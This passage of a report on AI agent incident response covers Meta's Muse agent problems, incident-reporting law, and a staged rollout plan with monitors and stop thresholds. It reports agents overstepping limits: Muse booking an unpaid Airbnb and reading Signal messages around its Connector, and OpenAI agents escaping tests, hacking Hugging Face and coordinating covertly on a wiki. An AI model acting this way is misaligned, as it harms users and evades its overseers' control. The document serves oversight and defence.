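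Another employee used Muse for fishing weather and tides. A response in November also listed his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never given Muse any bank account information or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him someone else's details. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

Muse sent a third employee a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She did not remember giving Muse access to other apps and called the reminder an extreme privacy violation. This case has the best evidence because Reuters reproduced the access.

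Constantin also mentions an employee who reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The booking is harmful wherever the agent got its information, because someone has to pay for the room. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what it does.

Early in November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that in the stray messages it appeared to be making things up in response, often about money or safety. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts later told Reuters that the examples were "isolated incidents" and that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations (invented content), which Meta had already addressed. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) described the messages as confirmed hallucinations but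 did not say who had confirmed this or how.

The explanation is plausible, since a model that has to start a conversation and has nothing to report may well produce a typical notification, such as a bank balance. But "many" allows for exceptions, and one real leak among two dozen invented notifications would matter more than all the others.

### How Muse could read Signal messages

End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between phones. The receiving phone then decrypts it and may display it in a notification. An app with permission to read notifications can read that text, so Muse did not have to break Signal's encryption.

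A colleague who replied to the employee's post had found that Muse had this permission by default on Android phones. Reuters then tested Muse with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. When they asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it used the notification permission. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

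These tests show that Muse could read Signal messages when testers asked it to. The employee's reminder arrived unprompted, so although notifications are its likely source, the tests do not prove it.

Meta says users agreed to the access. It told Fortune that Android users must opt in to notification access for any app, and that Mac users must confirm Muse's permissions twice. The colleague's account seems to contradict this, but people may accept a permission during setup without realizing that it covers the text of private messages. Employees also use different versions of Muse than the public does.

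Meta's defense would be weak even if every user had clicked "allow". Meta assured users that they had full control over which apps they linked through Muse's "Connector" tool, so someone who had never connected Signal would reasonably conclude that Muse could not read it. In the tests, Muse bypassed the Connector. The sister, whose message it was, had not agreed to anything.

A provider could monitor for this from the first day without a classifier. Whenever the agent reads text from an app, a simple program can check whether the user connected that app, and it should send an alert if they did not.

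### Telling the explanations apart

Invented content, mixed-up accounts and broad permissions can all put the same message on a user's screen. To tell which one occurred, a provider needs a log of everything the model received, with each piece labeled by its source account and app. In the fishing case, an engineer would find the message and search the session's input for the two balances.

| Explanation | What the engineer would find | Appropriate response |
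|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The balances are in the model's output but nowhere in its input | Rewrite or remove the prompts for unrequested messages |
| Mixed-up accounts, wrong input | The balances are in the input, labeled with another user's account | Stop the affected feature for everyone |
| Mixed-up accounts, wrong delivery | The message is missing from this user's session and present in another's | Stop the affected feature for everyone |
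| Broad permissions | The balances are in the input and came from the user's own phone | Narrow the permission and ask users again |

The labels could be wrong if the fault that mixed up the accounts also affected the log, so a useful second check is to search other users' records for the same balances. There are a million possible balances below $10,000, counting cents. If they were equally common and a million users had a Capital One balance on record, an invented figure would match about one of those users by chance. Searching for both balances together is much more informative, because an accidental match among a million users would occur only about once in a million searches. A program can run the search and return only yes or no, so no employee has to read strangers' finances. A match would be strong evidence of a leak, but finding no match would not rule one out, since the real balances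 may have changed or the provider may have deleted the record.

Meta's separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely, but a system outside them, such as one that delivers messages, could still confuse two accounts.

### Why a leak is different from an invention

One confirmed leak would prove that accounts are not fully isolated from each other, but the provider could not tell from it how many other people were affected. Those people would probably not complain, because the evidence would be on a stranger's phone. Rolling back the feature also would not undo the disclosure. These reasons justify stopping the feature after one case, just as OpenAI stopped training in September after a single escape.

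An invented balance mainly affects the person who receives it, and that person can often tell it is false. A provider can tolerate a low rate of such errors and monitor it with Wald's test. The tolerated rate should be much lower if the agent acts on information it has invented, for example by paying a bill with money the user doesn't have.

Made-up messages also make real leaks harder to find. If 24 out of 25 alarming messages are made up, staff will be inclined to dismiss the twenty-fifth without checking. Meta therefore had good reason to fix the built-in prompts quickly, even if no data had leaked.

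### Acting before the cause is known

Suppose a million people use an agent each day, and staff think there is a 10% chance that it is mixing up accounts. If it is, 1 user in 100,000 receives somebody else's data each day. Waiting a week for certainty would expose seven people's data on average (10 a day for seven days, multiplied by 10%). If staff turned off unrequested messages for that week, users would lose only some suggestions, so this seems worthwhile even though a leak is unlikely. Shutting down the whole agent on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

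A provider that receives a report like the fisherman's could take these steps on the same day:

1. Save the relevant logs before any routine deletion.
2. Ask the user whether the information could be their own.
3. Turn off unrequested messages for everyone, and let the agent keep answering requests.
4. Stop advertising the agent and opening it to new countries.
5. Start the log check, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours.

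If the check has not ruled out a leak by the deadline, the provider should act as if there is one and turn off every feature that could be exposing data. Without a deadline, an unexplained report can stay open for weeks while the number of users grows. At its average rate, Muse would gain about 2 million downloads during a two-week investigation.

The provider can also check for leaks directly by creating test accounts with distinctive false information, such as a balance at a made-up bank. If that bank's name appears in another user's messages, information is almost certainly leaking between accounts. A few test accounts could easily miss a rare fault, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that there are no leaks.

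Meta has not published what it changed or when, or whether it checked the logs in this way. On December 7, 19 days after the Reuters report, Meta announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that the agent was available in the EU. Meta may have ruled out a leak by then, but outsiders cannot tell.

### Employees as an early-warning group

Meta's employees were good at noticing problems. They used Muse with their own phones and contacts, so they could recognize a message that wasn't theirs. They also knew enough about software to suspect what one of them called a "cross-account context leak" and to find the Android permission in the settings. Their reports were far more specific than the unease expressed by the expert testers whom OpenAI overruled in 2025.

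A provider can't conclude that incidents are rare just because its staff reported only a few dozen. If 20,000 employees used Muse and 25 of them had an unwanted experience, the same rate among 10 million people would mean 12,500 cases. The real figure could be much lower, since employees test unreleased functions, or higher, since many people never report a problem.

Posting on an internal forum lets colleagues compare experiences, but a post may go unanswered, or everyone may accept one general explanation without checking the individual cases. In a proper reporting system, each report has a severity rating, a link to the session's log, and a named person who must respond by a set time. That person can close the report only by recording the evidence for the explanation. The system also groups similar reports, so a fifth report of a stray bank balance raises the priority of the other four.

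Meta already rates the severity of some incidents. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reported in June that a leak had made employees' private conversations and performance data accessible across the company. Meta rated the leak SEV 2, on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), and paused the training program. Meta has not disclosed whether any of the posts about Muse received a rating.

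### The feature Meta withdrew in July

Two months before launching the agent, Meta released Muse Image, a separate image model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that people could tag an Instagram account and have the model use that account's public photos in a new image. The feature was on by default, and people had to opt out. Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* reports that the backlash was almost immediate, and that Meta removed the feature within four days and admitted it had "missed the mark". Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says the feature lasted a week.

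In October, Meta also suspended the Muse agent feature that let users share a conversation through a link. Each link's hostname (the part of a web address that identifies the server) contained the conversation's title and a random code, and some companies keep searchable records of the hostnames that browsers look up. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) describes how the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 links in such records. Claroc opened a few hundred and found mostly unremarkable pages, but also a loan application and a revenue review marked for a chief executive. Claroc reported the problem on October 8, and *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reported the suspension on October 20.

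| Case in 2026 | Was the problem confirmed? | Meta's known response |
|---|---|---|
| June: employees' data exposed inside the company | Yes | Paused the program |
| July: Instagram photos used by default | Yes, the feature worked as Meta had announced | Removed it within about a week |
| October: strangers could find shared chats | Yes, although Claroc found no evidence of misuse | Suspended sharing within 12 days |
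| November: stray messages from Muse | Not publicly | Said it had addressed many of them |

Public anger probably explains much of Meta's speed in July. People could see what the feature did to their own photos, but they did not know about the employees' posts until Reuters described them. Anger does not explain the October suspension well, because that followed a technical report about a flaw most users would never have noticed. Press attention may still have influenced the timing, since Meta announced the suspension in a statement to The Verge, a technology news site.

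Severity doesn't explain the pattern well. If Muse was revealing real bank balances, that was arguably worse than making pictures from already public photos. But the July feature affected people who had never chosen to use it, and there was no doubt that it was making the pictures.

Ease of removal fits better, because Meta could drop the photo feature or chat sharing and leave the rest of each product intact. It could presumably have turned off Muse's unrequested messages too, but proactive help was one of the agent's selling points, and Meta expects Muse to help bring in billions of dollars.

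The most consistent difference is that Meta knew what was wrong in the first three cases. This is tentative with only four cases, but it points to a bad incentive. If a provider stops a feature only after confirming a fault, it can keep the feature running longer by investigating slowly. A rule that stops the feature when the deadline passes gives the provider a reason to investigate quickly.

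## Legal deadlines for reporting an incident

Providers set most deadlines themselves, but the law sets them in serious cases. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the authorities, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. All three laws mainly cover severe harm, so a provider can meet every legal deadline and still react far too late.

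### What each law requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

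- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a deadline in days. It requires providers to report "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, is more specific. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has signed the whole code, which allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code allows ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. Article 73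 of the Act sets separate deadlines, also between two and fifteen days, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
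- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

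The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the report's contents as the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

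New York originally planned its own definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the amended RAISE Act adopts California's. The act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It differs from California's law mainly in how quickly developers must report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a deadline of 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. Developers can add information later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so they can report before they finish investigating.

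| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | When the provider learns that its model was involved | 2 days: disrupted critical infrastructure<br>5 days: serious cybersecurity breach<br>10 days: death<br>15 days: other serious harm | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
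| California, SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The attorney general enforces the law in both states. IRMI, an insurance publisher, points out that private individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

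### A data leak on day four

Suppose a provider launches an agent that organizes companies' files and shares them with clients. On day four, the provider learns that the agent has made folders public at three firms, exposing the names and addresses of 40,000 customers, many of them in the EU. The provider is large enough for all three laws to cover it, and it has signed the code of practice.

The provider probably doesn't have to report the incident to California. Nobody has been hurt, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. At $200 per customer, the leak would cost $8 million, and it would have to affect 5 million customers to reach the threshold. But if the agent had disguised its actions to get past the provider's monitor, the provider would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, the report would be due by day 19.

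New York's definition leads to the same answer. If the leak happened in January 2027 and did qualify, the provider would have only until day 7 to report it.

The EU deadline is harder to determine. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right there, so the leak could fall into the third category. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission intends to count only significant, large-scale interference with rights. Its examples are systematic, such as credit scoring that excludes people from certain regions. A single leak affecting 40,000 people might qualify, which would make the code's deadline day 19. If the agent got around an access control to reach the files, the leak could also be a serious cybersecurity breach, with a deadline of day 9. The provider may not know on day 4 how the agent got in, so it should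 plan for day 9.

The most urgent duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company responsible for personal data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In this case, the three firms are probably the responsible companies. A provider that handles data on their behalf must inform them without undue delay. If it tells them on day 4, their notices are due by day 7. The firms would also need to check US state laws on data breaches.

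### What the thresholds leave out

The agent failures that led providers to act in 2025 and 2026, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, all caused far less than $1 billion in damage. With Wald's test, a provider can stop a rollout after as few as two harmful sessions. If the provider waited for a critical safety incident, in most cases somebody would already be injured or dead.

California's fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed, but it is hard to use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face intrusion. The models broke out of their test environment to steal the answers to a benchmark, but it is unclear whether they deceived OpenAI or simply used every available route. It is even less clear that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object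 that a developer often can't answer these questions without investigating, even though the purpose of a report is to get that information to the government. They would prefer a wider duty to report unexpected behavior and security failures, with little paperwork.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the EU's code of practice covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories don't have to report each one, but they must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. A provider therefore needs to record near misses from the first day.

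Companies still have a lot of discretion over what they report. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, although nobody has shown that the episode caused measurable harm. Hennis suggests that filing was easier because the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had not reported another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

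Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office. This shows a weakness in any deadline that starts at discovery, because a provider that monitors poorly finds incidents later, if at all, and so gets a later deadline for reporting them. Automated monitoring alone would not solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

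### OpenAI's incident procedure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code. Its section on incidents summarizes an internal plan that deliberately defines an incident more broadly than the law does, so staff can start responding before anyone has decided whether the law applies.

OpenAI can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators or the press, and it also reviews activity outside its own products. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams contain the damage and investigate the incident's cause, extent and effects. OpenAI also determines whether it must report the incident to an authority and whether to contact anyone voluntarily.

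Other providers could copy this structure, but they would have to supply the severity levels, the time allowed for each step and the person who decides whether to report, because the framework does not give them. It describes external reporting last, after investigation and repair. If OpenAI followed that order, it could easily miss New York's deadline, since 72 hours may pass before engineers find the cause. A lawyer should join at triage and start tracking the deadline under each law that might apply.

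OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which it may also have to report. An agent that leaks files could fall under either plan. Anthropic lost time in 2025 when it classified a report of a similar weakness as a model safety issue and closed it. A provider with two plans should therefore send unclear cases through both.

### Enforcement in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including for incomplete answers to its questions. By the end of that month, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

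The requests cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Henna Virkkunen, who leads the EU's technology policy (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke out of tests and hacked other organizations, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

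On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

California went to court first, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the allegation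 that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, which is consistent with SB 53's narrow reporting duty. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of the 80 episodes unless one injured somebody or met the test for deception. But a provider can still be sued over incidents it had no duty to report, and its internal records can be subpoenaed. Providers therefore have good reason to record why they decided not to report an incident at the time they make that decision.

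### Does testing count as research?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act did not apply to the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. On this reading, OpenAI had no duties under Article 55, including the duty to report, for the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

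MLex (2026) notes, however, that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, but its agents attacked a real company. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

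The reply is more convincing for some models than for others. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI released it commercially the same month. If it was already on the EU market at the time, the exemption would be hard to apply. For a model that was never released, the companies' reading fits the Act's text better, even if it leaves a dangerous gap. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to close that gap.

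The dispute matters less for an ordinary launch, because the underlying model is on the market once EU customers can use it. Calling a new capability a "research preview" is unlikely to change that. Before release, when only employees can use the model, a provider that finds a serious fault may have no clear duty to report it in the EU. It can still prepare the report it would have to file if the same fault appeared after launch.

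## A worked plan for the first thirty days

Reporting laws apply mainly after severe harm, and the provider decides how to run a launch. This plan is for a hypothetical company with a million subscribers that is about to release an agent that can operate a computer and write and run code. The company will offer the agent first to 1,000 volunteers, then to 5% of subscribers, and then to everyone.

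All the numbers in the company's plan are illustrative. The volunteers each run three sessions a day, for a total of 3,000 a day. Other subscribers average one session every two days, which makes 25,000 sessions a day at the 5% stage and 500,000 at full release. A provider with different traffic or permissions would need different figures, but could work them out the same way.

### Published thresholds

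No major provider appears to have published a rate of harm at which it would pause a released agent. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. xAI's policy mentions automatic alerts when a threshold is crossed, but the review's summary gives no figures. Companies may well have unpublished numbers.

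OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for what a model is capable of, such as a "High" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI won't deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. These thresholds don't help a provider decide how many deleted folders justify a pause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios, so this may change. The company's separate governance framework commits it to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A provider could record its thresholds for an agent in the same kind of document.

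The closest published numbers are in OpenAI's August rules for training, testing and internal use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole sequence could take an hour. The rules don't cover customers' sessions.

Researchers can't supply the missing numbers either. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and that developers set acceptable failure rates project by project.

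### Three kinds of threshold

The idea of grading responses to a released model's faults owes much to *Deployment corrections*, in which O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted the possible restrictions into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They took much of the list from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues and added a process, borrowed from cybersecurity, for preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes up the proposal and stresses that such restrictions need preset thresholds and continuous logging.

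O'Brien and colleagues were thinking of catastrophes far worse than a lost folder, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. But their approach suits agents well, because a provider can restrict an agent in many ways without shutting it down, for example by removing its ability to delete, browse the web or work unattended.

They recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for shutdown. The invented company uses three kinds.

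A stop event, such as one user's data reaching another user, ends access for everyone. A single event is enough because it must be both confirmed and of the worst kind. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for training, where a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

A growth limit is a rate, measured against a control group or a level the company has decided to tolerate. When a signal crosses the limit, the company stops admitting new users, but existing users keep the agent. Growth limits are for faults that people can recover from.

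The investigation deadline follows the one suggested for Muse. When nobody can yet explain a serious report, staff turn off the suspected feature at once and have 24 hours to find the cause. If they haven't found it by then, the company acts as if the report were true.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* instead advises operators to send performance anomalies to automated investigation and behavioral ones to human review, and to escalate security problems immediately. This keeps the queues manageable, but someone must first classify each problem. A stray message about a stranger's coffee table, for example, could be odd behavior or a data leak. An investigation deadline lets the company act before it knows which type of problem it has.

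### The signals

All figures in the table are illustrative. The company fixes them before launch, and each signal has one owner, who must answer for it.

| Signal | Source | Baseline | Threshold | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions without permission | Action logs, monitor, reports of lost files | Tolerated rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions | Two apparent cases in the first 21,000 sessions | Stop enlargement; require confirmation of every deletion | Agent safety lead |
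| Data crossing between accounts | Test accounts with invented data, input logs, user reports | No cases | One confirmed case | Stop access for everyone | Security lead |
| Successful prompt injection | Injection classifiers, reports from users and researchers | Success rate in tests before launch | One confirmed theft of data or money, until full release | Turn off web browsing until engineers block the attack | Security lead |
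| Misuse patterns | Summaries of each user's activity and of patterns across accounts | Misuse of the company's earlier products | The same serious abuse from two unrelated accounts | Ban the accounts; stop enlargement until a block is ready | Misuse lead |
| Interruptions and undo requests | Product logs | Employees with similar experience, then week one | 50% above baseline for two days | Stop enlargement; read 50 of the sessions | Product lead |
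| Monitor coverage | 100 planted bad sessions a week; share of sessions with complete logs | 90 caught; 99% logged | 80 or fewer caught, or under 95% logged | Stop enlargement; leave unlogged sessions out of the count | Monitoring lead |
| Complaints | Support requests, feedback button, public posts | Randomly chosen control group | 30% above control in a week | Stop enlargement | Support lead |
| | | | One serious report that nobody can explain | Turn off the suspected feature; start the 24-hour deadline | Duty lead |
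| Outside vulnerability reports | Bug bounty, security email address | No open serious reports | One credible serious report | Restrict the feature; try to reproduce the flaw within 24 hours; stop enlargement until it is fixed | Security lead |

The deletion limit comes from the sequential test described earlier, adjusted for a monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions. The limit counts apparent cases because a delay in admitting new users does little harm. Stopping everyone's access would do much more harm, so stop events need confirmation.

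The company divides the number of unwanted deletions by the number of sessions, because a count alone doesn't show how common the problem is. Five deletions in a week would be 1 in 4,200 sessions among the volunteers but 1 in 700,000 at full release. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that AI incident records rarely include how much people used the system, so they usually can't be turned into rates. The rate per session can mislead if sessions get longer, so the company also divides by the number of deletion commands.

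The complaint limit works only at the 5% stage, when the company can compare 50,000 randomly chosen users with 50,000 others who are still waiting. If each group normally sends about 100 complaints a week, the group with the agent will send at least 30% more than the other by chance only about one week in thirty. During the preview, two groups of 1,000 would send about two complaints each, too few to compare, so staff read them all.

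A complaint limit can also be much looser than it looks. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, service shuts down automatically when users mark 3% of a model's responses as unsatisfactory. The model has been hijacking other users' requests, and 15% of responses are wrong, but users see only about a tenth of those. Even if every user who sees a wrong response complains, complaints reach only 1.5%. They don't reach 3% until 30% of responses are wrong, which takes about another hour.

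The injection threshold has to change as more people use the agent. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 contains an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, or one success per million sessions. The company would then expect a success about every eleven months in the preview, every 40 days at 5%, and every two days at full release. Turning off browsing after one theft is reasonable for the first two groups. With a million users, that rule would turn browsing off too often for it to be useful, so the company would instead block each new attack within hours and set a limit on the rate of successful attacks.

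A set of 100 planted sessions is enough to detect a real decline in monitor coverage. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions on average would catch 80 or fewer of the 100 in only about one week in 500.

### Who may stop the release

O'Brien and colleagues cite the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt it. Amazon has similarly let its customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. In the case of the hijacked requests, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team shuts the model down without asking them.

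OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a slower decision process. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process suits a launch, which can wait for a meeting. During a leak, a six-hour wait for an executive would let another 6,250 sessions run at the 5% stage, or 125,000 at full release.

The invented company therefore makes the agent easier to stop than to restart. Any reviewer or engineer on duty can turn off a feature for 24 hours. A duty lead, available day and night, can stop all access without anyone else's approval. Software can also stop all access if fake data from a test account appears in someone else's session, because that has almost no innocent explanation. Only a release board can restore access, and its members include the heads of safety and security but nobody whose pay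 depends on the agent's growth.

Anyone with these powers can use them even if no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such manual triggers because nobody can list every failure beforehand.

### The calendar

To allow for late discoveries, a session counts as harmless only once it is a week old, while a harmful one counts immediately.

| Time | Who has access | Sessions in this stage by the end | Decision |
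|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Employees | No minimum | Launch only after a successful rehearsal |
| Hours 0 to 72 | 1,000 volunteers | 9,000 | Continue, restrict or stop |
| Rest of week one | 1,000 volunteers | 21,000 | No enlargement, however good the figures |
| Days 8 to 17 | 1,000 volunteers | 51,000 | Enlarge after 27,800 week-old sessions without harm |
| Days 18 to 29 | 5% of subscribers | 300,000 | Hold, restrict or stop |
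| Day 30 | 5% of subscribers | 325,000 | Open to all after 125,000 week-old sessions without harm |

Before launch, the team rehearses stopping new sessions, ending those in progress, revoking the agent's credentials and restoring deleted files, and times each step. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes "Time-to-Contain" as one measure of an agent's security, and a rehearsal is the safest way to measure it. The rehearsal has to be large enough, because a stop that works for the preview's volunteers may still fail at full release. If sessions last ten minutes on average, about 20 are running at any moment in the preview and about 3,500 in the full release.

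For each check, staff also record what it measures, its version, and what happens if the agent fails it. Lonkar recommends recording these details and adds that a high task score should never make up for breaking a mandatory limit. The company tells volunteers that it may withdraw the agent without notice, and it keeps the earlier product ready for them.

The launch is on a Tuesday so that the first 72 hours fall on working days, unlike the first 72 hours of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The volunteers produce few enough sessions in this period for close reading. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good sessions produces about 30 false alarms a day, which take two and a half hours to review. Reviewers read every flagged session, along with 100 unflagged sessions chosen at random. After 9,000 sessions without harm, the company has learned only that the agent has no common fault that people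 notice quickly.

For the rest of week one, no session is old enough to count as harmless. Meanwhile, the company measures how often new users interrupt the agent and undo its work. On day seven it asks every volunteer whether anything has gone missing or changed unexpectedly, which should uncover some problems sooner than volunteers would have noticed them on their own.

For the first expansion, the company applies the two rates from the earlier example to unrequested deletions, treating 1 in 100,000 sessions as acceptable and 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. If no session includes an unrequested deletion, the release passes the sequential test on day 17. One such session raises the number of sessions required to 56,200 and moves the earliest passing date to day 26.

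At the 5% stage, the company watches the first 72 hours as closely as it did at launch. The monitor's false alarms rise to 250 a day, which would take 21 hours to read, so a second monitor now filters them. The main benefit of this stage is that more people use the capability. If none of 50,000 users encounters a fault that depends on how people arrange their folders, the upper limit on the number of people affected falls from 3,000 in a million to 60 in a million.

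The company avoids changing the agent during a stage. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid once the model, its instructions or its tools change. If the company installed a new model on day 12 of the preview, it would have to start counting again and could not expand access before day 29. It still installs urgent security fixes, then repeats the tests for anything they could have affected.

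For full release, the company tightens both rates. It will tolerate 1 unrequested deletion in 200,000 sessions, which is 2.5 a day when everyone is using the agent, but not 1 in 40,000, which is 12.5 a day. It chose the second rate because its support staff can restore about a dozen people's files a day. If the files could not be restored, neither rate would be acceptable, and the agent should not have permission to delete them.

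If no session causes harm, the agent passes the stricter test on day 29. One harmful session delays that to day 33. An agent that causes harm in exactly 1 session in 200,000 therefore has about an even chance of passing both tests by day 30, so the company should not promise a date.

On day 30, the release board also checks that no serious report is open, that the monitor still catches planted sessions, and that reviewers can handle twenty times the traffic. The board can then open the agent to everyone, hold it at 5%, remove a permission or pause it.

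### An incident that ends in a pause

At 02:10 on day 20, a user reports that a spreadsheet made by the agent contains customer names from a company she has never heard of. The reviewer on duty can't explain it. He turns off the agent's file access for all users and starts the 24-hour deadline.

At 04:00, an engineer finds the names in the session's input, labeled with another user's account. This confirms a stop event. The duty lead ends all access five minutes later, without waking an executive, and alerts the company's lawyer, who checks the reporting deadlines.

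By noon, engineers have found the cause: when a virtual machine crashes and restarts, it sometimes loads the previous user's temporary folder. About 1 session in 1,000 includes such a restart, so there have been roughly 110 since launch. According to the logs, four of those restarts exposed files. The company contacts everyone involved and deletes the stray copies on its own servers.

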